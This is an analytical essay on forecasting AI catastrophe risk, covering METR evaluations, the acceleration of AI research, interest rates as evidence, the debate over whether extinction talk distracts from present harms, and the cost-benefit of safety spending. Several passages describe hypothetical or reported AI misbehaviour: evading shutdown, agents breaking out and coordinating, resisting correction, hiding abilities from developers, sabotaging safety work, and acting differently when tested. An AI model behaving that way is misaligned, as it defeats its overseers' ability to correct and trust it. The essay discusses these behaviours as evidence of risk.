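The question in the table's top row brought the two sides closer together than any other. It was whether METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. The effect can be calculated for a typical pair, whom the institute calls Yael and Blake.

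Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a belief:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Yael, from the worried group, put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9%, or odds of 0.297 to 1. Yael gave the METR finding a 31.5% chance and would raise the risk estimate to 30.5% if it occurred. These answers imply that Yael expected the finding in 42% of futures that end in catastrophe and 28% of those that do not, a ratio of about 1.48. Multiplying the original odds by this ratio gives 0.44 to 1, or 30.5%. Without the finding, the ratio would be 58% to 72%, or 0.81, and Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4%.

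Blake, a sceptic, started at 0.20% and would go to 0.22% after the finding and 0.196% without it. The implied ratio is only 1.1.

The two started 22.7 percentage points apart. The gap would grow to 30.3 points if METR found the dangerous abilities. If it did not, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points, mainly because Yael would worry less. The institute weighted these cases using a 22% chance of the finding, a compromise between the two forecasts, and reported an expected gap of 21.5 points. One of the best questions that 22 people could find in two months would therefore be expected to remove about 5% of the disagreement.

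To move from 0.2% to 20%, Blake would need evidence 125 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. About twelve independent findings, each with Yael's ratio of 1.48, would be enough, but findings about AI are rarely independent.

The institute also compared each crux with a perfect oracle, which would simply tell people whether the catastrophe will happen. Its figures correspond to a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy. For a probability *p*, this is

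H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is zero when someone is certain and highest when they put the probability at 50%. Learning METR's answer would lower Yael's entropy by 1.4% on average, whereas the oracle would reduce it to zero. For each participant's own best question, the institute found a median reduction of about 5% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics.

People also disagreed about what a "yes" from METR would mean. One sceptic pointed out that the abilities might barely work, and that discovering them would prompt people to build better safeguards. A few worried participants said a "yes" would reassure them, since it would show that evaluators can catch such abilities early. The break-outs by AI agents in 2026 are clearly relevant, but a few escapes do not establish that AI can support itself and keep evading its owners, which a "yes" requires.

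The study had 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what most experts would count as evidence. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, compared with 31 for the worried group. All the answers date from the weeks after GPT-4 came out, so the same people might choose different cruxes today.

### Conditional trees and reciprocal scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute asked about each crux separately, so it doesn't know how people would react if several happened together. A conditional tree addresses this by putting the questions in order and having forecasters make a new forecast at every branch. In another project, the institute has used AI experts' forecasts to look for the most informative tree.

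A hypothetical probability tree shows the benefit. Suppose there is a 30% chance that by 2030 evaluators find AI that can copy itself and evade shutdown, and that if they do, there is a 60% chance that over the next five years people remove every such system that gets loose.

| What happens | Chance of this path | Risk of catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No such AI by 2030 | 70% | 5% |
| Such AI exists, and people remove it every time | 18% | 10% |
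| Such AI exists, and people sometimes fail to remove it | 12% | 35% |

The overall risk is 9.5%. It rises to 20% if evaluators find the dangerous AI, but drops back to 10% if people then contain it. A forecaster who had asked only the 2030 question would have seen the rise but missed the later drop.

Trees quickly become too large to fill in. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 paths, and people have to imagine the world each one describes before they can give a sensible forecast for it. The final forecasts still concern 2100, so a tree makes someone's reasoning easier to check but doesn't show that it is right.

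Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters within days, even for a question about the next century. The organiser divides skilled forecasters into two teams that cannot talk to each other, and pays each person according to how closely they predict the other team's median forecast. If everyone expects the other team to think hard and answer honestly, the best way to match its forecast is to work out the most accurate answer.

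The method depends on that expectation. If both teams have read that AI researchers put the risk at 5%, they can all answer 5% and get a perfect score, whatever the true risk is. The method also discourages forecasters from using private information. Suppose a forecaster has seen worrying results from an unreleased system and believes the risk is 20%, while the other team will say 5%. The forecaster would get a squared error of 0.0225 for answering 20% and zero for answering 5%. The 2023 project suggests another difficulty. If one team consisted of sceptics and the other of worried specialists, each would only learn to predict the other's opinion.

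*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting platform that would use early indicators and related methods of comparing forecasters with one another. The platform would label these scores provisional and keep them separate from scores based on actual outcomes. That seems right, because a reciprocal score measures how well someone understands informed opinion, and informed opinion about AI has often been wrong.

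### How long a task AI can complete

Measured trends do not depend on what people believe. METR gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and compares the results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. Its 80% horizon is shorter because the system must succeed in 80% of its attempts.

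An AI with a 12-hour horizon does not necessarily work for 12 hours and might finish in a few minutes. The horizon also does not mean that AI could take over a programmer's job for a day and a half, since real jobs include vague instructions, colleagues and mistakes that nobody notices for months.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, when the best model's was about five. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that this already looked too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours. But the 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the previous model's estimate. The interval was wide because METR had few tasks that long and had sometimes guessed how much time people would need for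 them.

METR first estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, *METR Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year.

Most of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel seems to have relied on the slower trend. When its eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. Starting from 1.5 hours, doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours on 31 December, while doubling every three and a half months gives almost eight. On 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened and before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already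 most of the increase the panel expected by the end of the year.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that AI would reach eight hours by 2030. Starting from the Mythos result, even the slower trend would reach that length by about February 2027.

By November METR needed harder tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used a new set that included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential, but the models' judgement lagged behind. When models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

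Task length is therefore good evidence about when AI will be able to do long, well-defined tasks, and weaker evidence about when it will choose good research directions without help. It is no evidence of what AI systems are trying to achieve, because an obedient system and a treacherous one could complete tasks of the same length.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Whether capable AI leads to an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, depends on how much AI helps with AI research. In November 2025, sceptics could still argue that nobody had observed any of the things a resulting catastrophe would require: AI that keeps improving itself, shows strategic awareness of its own, and develops lethal goals that people cannot correct.

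METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far on self-improvement. A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power, staff and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

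The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Either Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

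Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's team were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. They guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI multiplies its speed by about 1.7. If the pace is only 1.4 times the old one, the multiplier is 1.3.

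The 80% figure is far less certain than the acceleration. METR thought that other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* recounts that Anthropic had also credited an earlier jump, in the Mythos preview, to human research after interviewing the people involved. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

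A simpler measure is the amount of code people produce. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher there achieves, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some colleagues disagree (Kwa 2026). Research output may have grown less than the amount of code. If it grew with the square root of the amount of code, for example, it would be 2.8 times as high. AI also tends to write more code than a job needs, which would make the true figure lower.

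Industry-wide revenue growth can appear to accelerate even when no company's growth does. The combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026 (Todd 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster.

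Some readers saw METR's result as a sign that full self-improvement was close. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put it less than a year away, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But a single doubling of speed is consistent with very different futures. Suppose an advance that used to take 12 months now takes six. If each later advance of the same size also takes six months, progress stays at twice its old speed. If each takes half as long as the one before, the sequence is 12, 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and an unlimited number of advances would fit into 24 months. The two futures first differ at the third advance, which takes six months in one and three in the other. Measurements over the next year could therefore distinguish them, at least at first.

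The first point of the sceptics' 2025 argument is out of date because AI is now speeding up AI research, although people still direct the work and nobody has shown that the process can sustain itself. The second point is weaker now that agents have broken out and coordinated with one another, as they did in 2026. The third still holds because developers have found plenty of misbehaviour but have not shown that any of it is impossible to correct.

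The argument was also weaker in 2025 than it may have seemed. *AI 2027* placed its most dramatic self-improvement in 2027. People who found the scenario convincing and people who thought it absurd therefore both expected to see nothing of the kind in 2025, so its absence that year couldn't favour either view.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses speed and danger separately. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

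### Interest rates as evidence

Financial markets might offer a test that doesn't depend on expert surveys. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone within a few decades, long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) would be high. Rates for loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so they concluded that markets either did not expect such AI soon or were badly wrong.

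The reasoning is the same for good and bad outcomes. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have less reason still. Lenders have to offer savers more interest to make them wait. A standard formula is

*r* = *δ* + *γg* + *h*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *δ* is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of their consumption, *γ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and *h* is the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, *γ* equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If people expected growth of 10% instead, the rate would be 11%.

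Interest rates are a much better test of forecasts of high extinction risk than of low risk. An extinction risk of 10% a year would add about ten percentage points to the rate, which would be obvious. The panel's median risk under rapid progress is about 0.2% a year. Even if all of that were extinction risk, it would add only about 0.2 points, and ordinary news about inflation or government borrowing can move rates by that much.

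Uncertain or delayed growth is also hard to detect from interest rates. Suppose investors think there is a 20% chance that growth will jump from 2% to 10% in twenty years. On the figures above, a 30-year loan would pay about 3.5% a year, only half a percentage point more than if they expected no jump. Even if they were sure of the jump, the loan would pay about 5.7%, because only the last ten years would be affected.

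The theory also depends on investors holding these beliefs and acting on them. Someone who expects extinction can borrow for thirty years and spend the money now, but a bank limits how much it will lend against a house or a salary. So a few convinced people can't move the price of government debt very far, and most traders may never have thought about the subject.

Interest rates also depend on who gains from AI. If growth enriches a small group while most savers fear for their jobs, those savers may put more money aside and push rates down. The formula misses this because it treats everybody as one average person. A rise in rates would also be ambiguous, because companies that borrow heavily to build data centres push rates up even if their investors expect only a profitable new product.

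Low rates in 2023 were therefore reasonable evidence that wealthy investors as a group did not expect doom or extreme growth soon. They were weaker evidence about what AI would do, because many well-informed people have underestimated its progress since then. High rates could support forecasts of rapid change only if ordinary causes did not explain them, and they would not show whether investors expected the change to be wonderful or fatal.

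### Signs of danger and signs of capability

An early event supports a long-run claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. By this standard, many of the most impressive results in AI are not evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because people who expect powerful AI to stay under control predicted them too.

Suppose someone initially thinks slow AI progress is 50% likely, fast progress under human control 40% likely, and fast progress that ends in loss of control 10% likely. AI then advances very quickly for a year, which they think had an 80% chance of happening in either fast future and a 10% chance in the slow one. Later, researchers find an AI system that keeps working against its developers after repeated attempts to correct it. They give this finding a 60% chance in the future that ends in loss of control, 20% in the fast future where humans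 keep control, and 10% in the slow one.

| Future | At the start | After the year of rapid progress | After the failed corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 50% | 11% | 4% |
| Fast, under control | 40% | 71% | 55% |
| Fast, control lost | 10% | 18% | 41% |

Rapid progress raises the risk from 10% to 18% because it makes the harmless slow future less likely. But only evidence about control can change the four-to-one ratio between the two fast futures. Without it, the risk can't go above 20% on this person's assumptions, however many more benchmarks AI beats.

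Time horizons and faster research are mostly evidence about timing. Better evidence of danger would be AI that sabotages safety work, hides abilities from its developers or returns to the same hidden aim after retraining, especially if these behaviours get worse as systems become more capable. Evidence of safety would be corrections that keep working on more capable systems, including systems whose developers did not design the tests. Good behaviour is weaker evidence if an AI can tell that someone is testing it, because a well-meaning system and a deceptive one would then both pass.

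Timing also explains part of the disagreement between the two groups in the 2023 study. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly should therefore matter more to the sceptics than their answers about individual cruxes suggest, at least if they think faster progress would bring the same dangers sooner. If they think the extra centuries would give people time to make AI safe, faster progress should worry them even more.

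Most of the study's questions will be resolved in 2030. The institute will then know which group better predicted AI developments over the decade, but it leaves open how much to trust that group's predictions about 2100.

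## Whether attention to extinction crowds out present harms

Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, thinks talk of extinction does damage long before anyone can test the forecasts. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she argues that executives market faulty systems as superintelligent and lobby to regulate themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing laws. This is one form of the distraction argument, that attention to a possible catastrophe draws effort away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and loss of privacy.

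The argument that attention to extinction crowds out present harms is part of an old dispute between presentists and futurists. It resurfaced in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew news coverage to extinction and the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, wrote that whatever the executives believe, such talk is "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms".

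### The argument at its strongest

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, give the most careful version of the crowding-out argument, on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. They take long-term risks seriously but object to a way of calculating that always ranks present harms lower, however severe they are. If extinction would prevent a trillion future lives, a project that lowers its probability by one in a million saves a million lives on average, more than almost any law against biased software could save.

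This is a good objection to estimates that depend on distant generations, but it is weaker against someone like Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who gives more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years. Even a 10% chance means about 800 million expected deaths among people now alive.

The argument that attention to extinction distracts from present harms combines three claims. The first is that people can worry about only so much, so fear of extinction makes them care less about bias or lost jobs. The second is that legislators and funders have limited time and money, so work on extinction leaves less for everything else. The third is that AI companies gain when the public discusses distant dangers instead of their current products. These claims need separate evidence, since voters might worry about both extinction and present harms even if their parliament has time for only one AI law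 a year.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the argument in two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies turn public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second is that these effects distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find most of the argument unsupported, though they allow that some distraction is possible. Their version is harder to defend than it needs to be, because someone making the argument could drop three of the four effects and still have a case.

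### What people worry about

The best evidence on public concern comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

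Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Later studies also asked how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. The adjusted p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

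| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
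| Impact of immediate harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently make them worry less about immediate harms. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

One result does support the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less if they happened, though the adjusted p-value narrowly missed the usual threshold. The larger third study did not reproduce this, and its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4 on a ten-point scale. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points, so if the effect is real, it is probably small.

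Five headlines on one occasion can't show what months of coverage do. The experiment also didn't test the most obvious way that news could distract people, which is by displacing other news. A newspaper that puts extinction on its front page has to move another story, perhaps one about a biased hiring system, and some readers will never see it. Participants could also raise all their ratings at once, whereas a voter choosing a candidate may have to decide which worry matters most.

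The autumn of 2026 was a rougher test because Americans heard about extinction for weeks. In August, before this surge in attention, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that people mainly feared losing jobs to AI. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) still found concern about jobs, and most people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Three weeks later, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) found a majority for each view in its title.

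These polls asked different questions. They also had no control group that had heard nothing about extinction, so concern about jobs or data centres might have been even higher without the warnings. But the older fears did not fade noticeably, as they should have if people could hold only one fear about AI.

### Laws and grants since 2023

Public opinion is only part of the argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

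Müller and Spielkamp point to the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research by 2023. They also describe a fellowship it funded that placed a technology adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. These examples show that people worried about existential risk have influence, but not that anyone working on present harms lost a grant or a hearing as a result. A funder that cares mainly about catastrophe might not have spent the $336 million on algorithmic bias instead.

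Swoboda and colleagues cite search trends and continued grants as evidence that interest in present harms held steady or grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, about $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, months after extinction had become a major news story, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. But foundations can take years to change their priorities, so grants made in 2023 are weak evidence of what they would do by 2026.

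Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" also rose after the spring of 2023. General interest in AI was growing too, so these searches might have risen faster without the talk of extinction. After controlling for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the association was indistinguishable from zero.

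Governments have mostly acted on both kinds of risk. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 addressed bias, fraud and job losses as well as dangers from the most powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025, including its safeguards against catastrophe, so fear of extinction can hardly explain his decision. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In the autumn of 2025 he signed a narrower law on such models and, two weeks later, one on companion chatbots.

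A better example for the critics is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held in November 2023. Three of its four sessions on risks covered topics related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues reply that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers, just as climate summits discuss global warming more than local air pollution. This explains the agenda, but the summit still took up two days that ministers could have spent on other issues.

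Some harms may get too little attention even if bias and deepfakes get plenty. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that company-led safety programmes and technical papers neglect addiction to AI and the loss of skills. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, expect harms that build up through daily use to be neglected too. For example, a chatbot that remembers its user can learn which flattery works, and the user may then tell it more. Li, Jiang and Liu attribute the neglect to a focus on both vivid catastrophes and "identifiable incidents". By that reasoning, a scandal over one racist algorithm could distract regulators from slow harms just as a story about extinction could.

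### What companies gain

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders have a commercial reason to warn that their product could kill everyone. The warning implies that the product is enormously powerful, and therefore worth enormous investment. Müller and Spielkamp add that distant risks cost a company nothing in the short term, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

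Funding for generative AI grew alongside the warnings, rising almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023 to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that the warnings caused this, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Lennard herself notes that AI stocks fell during the warnings of September 2026. A few days of losses don't rule out a longer-term gain, but if the warnings worked as a sales pitch, stocks should have risen.

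Companies have also hidden dangers instead of advertising them. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. Some executives have made the distraction argument themselves. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wanted full attention on current problems and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. A company can evidently benefit from emphasising either present or future risks, depending on which rules it wants to avoid.

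The suspicion is more convincing when it concerns how companies respond to regulation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) warns that if "safety" comes to mean only preventing future catastrophes, developers can talk about safety while resisting effective rules. OpenAI's conduct partly fits this warning. Its chief executive signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, yet in 2024 the company opposed California's bill on catastrophic risks. This is evidence against treating the company's warnings as a promise to accept regulation, but it doesn't show that the warnings were false. It also counts somewhat against the idea that companies prefer laws about catastrophe.

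In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball worries less about money than about who counts as an expert. He thinks the industry has set the terms of debate for years, so journalists assume the people who build AI know best what it will do. He is right that skill at building a system does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on society. But many of those who signed the 2023 statement were academics with no company to promote, and Coxon gave his warning as he left his company.

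People's motives are a poor guide to whether their claims are true, and critics who appeal to motives must accept having their own questioned. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the assessment of the distraction argument, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. His job is a reason to check his evidence carefully, but not to reject it.

### Judging a risk and arguing about its politics

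Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, want people to separate two questions that the dispute conflates: how likely and how harmful an event would be, and who gains or loses power when people discuss it. Gebru could be completely right about the lobbying, and Hubinger could also be right about the danger.

Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management for the question of likelihood and harm. A chemical company, for example, plans both for a spill next week and for the day when its whole business may become unsustainable, without treating either plan as a distraction from the other. Sætra and Danaher place each AI risk on a grid of likelihood and impact. They tentatively put bias at very high likelihood and moderate impact, and human extinction by runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk,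 reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A critic could therefore accept that extinction is possible and still argue for tolerating the risk for now, which would give the two camps something definite to debate.

The grid shows where people disagree but can't settle the disagreements. Paul Christiano, who sees a high risk of takeover within three years, would reject the word "low". Some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they think choosing which risks to measure is political. Sætra and Danaher accept that their method won't win over those who think talk of existential risk hides a sinister ideology, but they fear that society may manage neither kind of risk if the camps never engage with each other.

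In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price objects to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and urged readers to discuss AI's actual risks. He argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people may ignore it. Doctors in emergency rooms already follow this rule when they treat many patients for heart attacks they are not having, because sending home one real case is so much worse than treating false alarms. The burden of proof therefore falls mainly on those who want to set the danger aside, and Price doubts that the editors of *Nature* had the expertise to meet that burden.

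Price estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe. Critics could object that almost any new technology would fail this test if someone imagined a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities people give for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on the expert estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthless, but even a reader who shares their doubts would need great confidence to put the risk below one in 10 million.

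Price's rule refutes the claim that nobody should discuss extinction. It doesn't help a government that takes the danger seriously decide where to assign its one team of inspectors. Price thinks good regulation must deal with both kinds of risk.

### The opposite worry

Concern about present harms might also delay preparation for worse ones. Newsom's 2024 veto may be an example. He feared that the bill would burden California's AI companies, but he also objected that it focused on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that might do as much damage. Attention to other AI risks thus helped to stop a law meant to prevent catastrophe, at least for a year. Such a delay matters most when a safeguard takes a long time to put in place.

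Writing from the political left, where the distraction argument is popular, Futrelle (2026) argues in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that recent reports of AI's destructive power call for fear and aggressive regulation. Distrust of AI companies can support either the distraction argument or Futrelle's position. If executives are as reckless as their critics believe, that is also a reason to worry about what their systems might do next.

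Work on present harms can also help a society prepare for existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp describe how human rights violations could weaken democracy and leave a society unable to coordinate against such a threat. Some rules, such as outside audits of AI systems and bans on certain military uses, would help with both kinds of risk directly. By contrast, removing racist material from training data may make a model fairer, but it would probably do nothing to stop a capable system from resisting shutdown. An auditor with legal access to a company's models could look for both problems, provided that the law requires it and the auditor is trained to find them.

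## Which risks justify planning by people alive now

Every safeguard against catastrophe costs money, including an auditor who looks for both kinds of problem. To decide how much protection to buy, governments already estimate how many deaths a measure such as a safer road junction will prevent, then multiply that number by the value of a statistical life. They derive this value from what people pay, or accept in extra wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. US agencies use figures of around $10 million.

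Suppose a country of 340 million people can cut the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Doing so would save an expected 340,000 of its inhabitants' lives (0.001 × 340 million). At $10 million per life, that is worth $3.4 trillion, or $10,000 per inhabitant. The calculation gives no weight to foreigners or to anyone not yet born.

### Two estimates for the United States

Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to disasters that kill at least five billion people. It uses Toby Ord's estimates for the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together, these imply that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

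They propose a ten-year package that includes vaccine prototypes, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. It would cost less than $400 billion, and they assume it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, saving an expected 181,500 American lives. They value each life at only $7 million and discount the benefit by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion, about $517 billion of it for Americans already alive. On assumptions they find more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

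AI safety and governance would get at most $10 billion of this money, so the total is weak evidence about AI alone. But even on the cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by one in 65,000.

The economist Charles Jones arrives at much larger sums in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of its output to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, more than an average American produces in a year.

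In the main case of Jones's model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's national output would remove half of the removable part. In the March 2025 version, the optimal spending is 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across ten million runs with different inputs, optimal spending averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

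The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Over ten years it would cost about $134,000 per person, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 to someone who values their life at $10 million. The model appears to compare one year's cost with the protection that ten years of spending buys. If the cost covers all ten years, the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the main case justifies no spending.

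Jones's result does not show that AI safety is a bad investment, because he assumed that spending does little to reduce the risk. By his formula, reducing it by 0.1 percentage points would cost about a third of a year's output, or $9 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that $400 billion would be enough for the same reduction. Nobody has measured either figure, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which one is closer to the truth.

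### The number nobody can check

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among 340 million people | Value at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 3.4 million | $34 trillion |
| 0.1 points | 340,000 | $3.4 trillion |
| 0.01 points | 34,000 | $340 billion |
| 0.001 points | 3,400 | $34 billion |

A $400 billion programme easily passes if it lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points and narrowly fails at 0.01. We will not be able to tell from experience which row is right. If the programme lowers the risk of extinction over a decade from 1% to 0.9%, the chance of a decade without extinction is 99.1%, compared with 99% if the programme has no effect. After such a decade, an observer who began 50% confident that the programme had lowered the risk would be 50.03% confident.

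Shulman and Thornley defend their figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that resemble ours as far as anyone can tell. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in every thousand of these worlds. This is a judgement, though it seems a modest one. Researchers can test parts of it, such as how often a monitoring system catches sabotage that testers have planted, but they can't yet test how often the system would catch a more capable AI that was trying to avoid detection.

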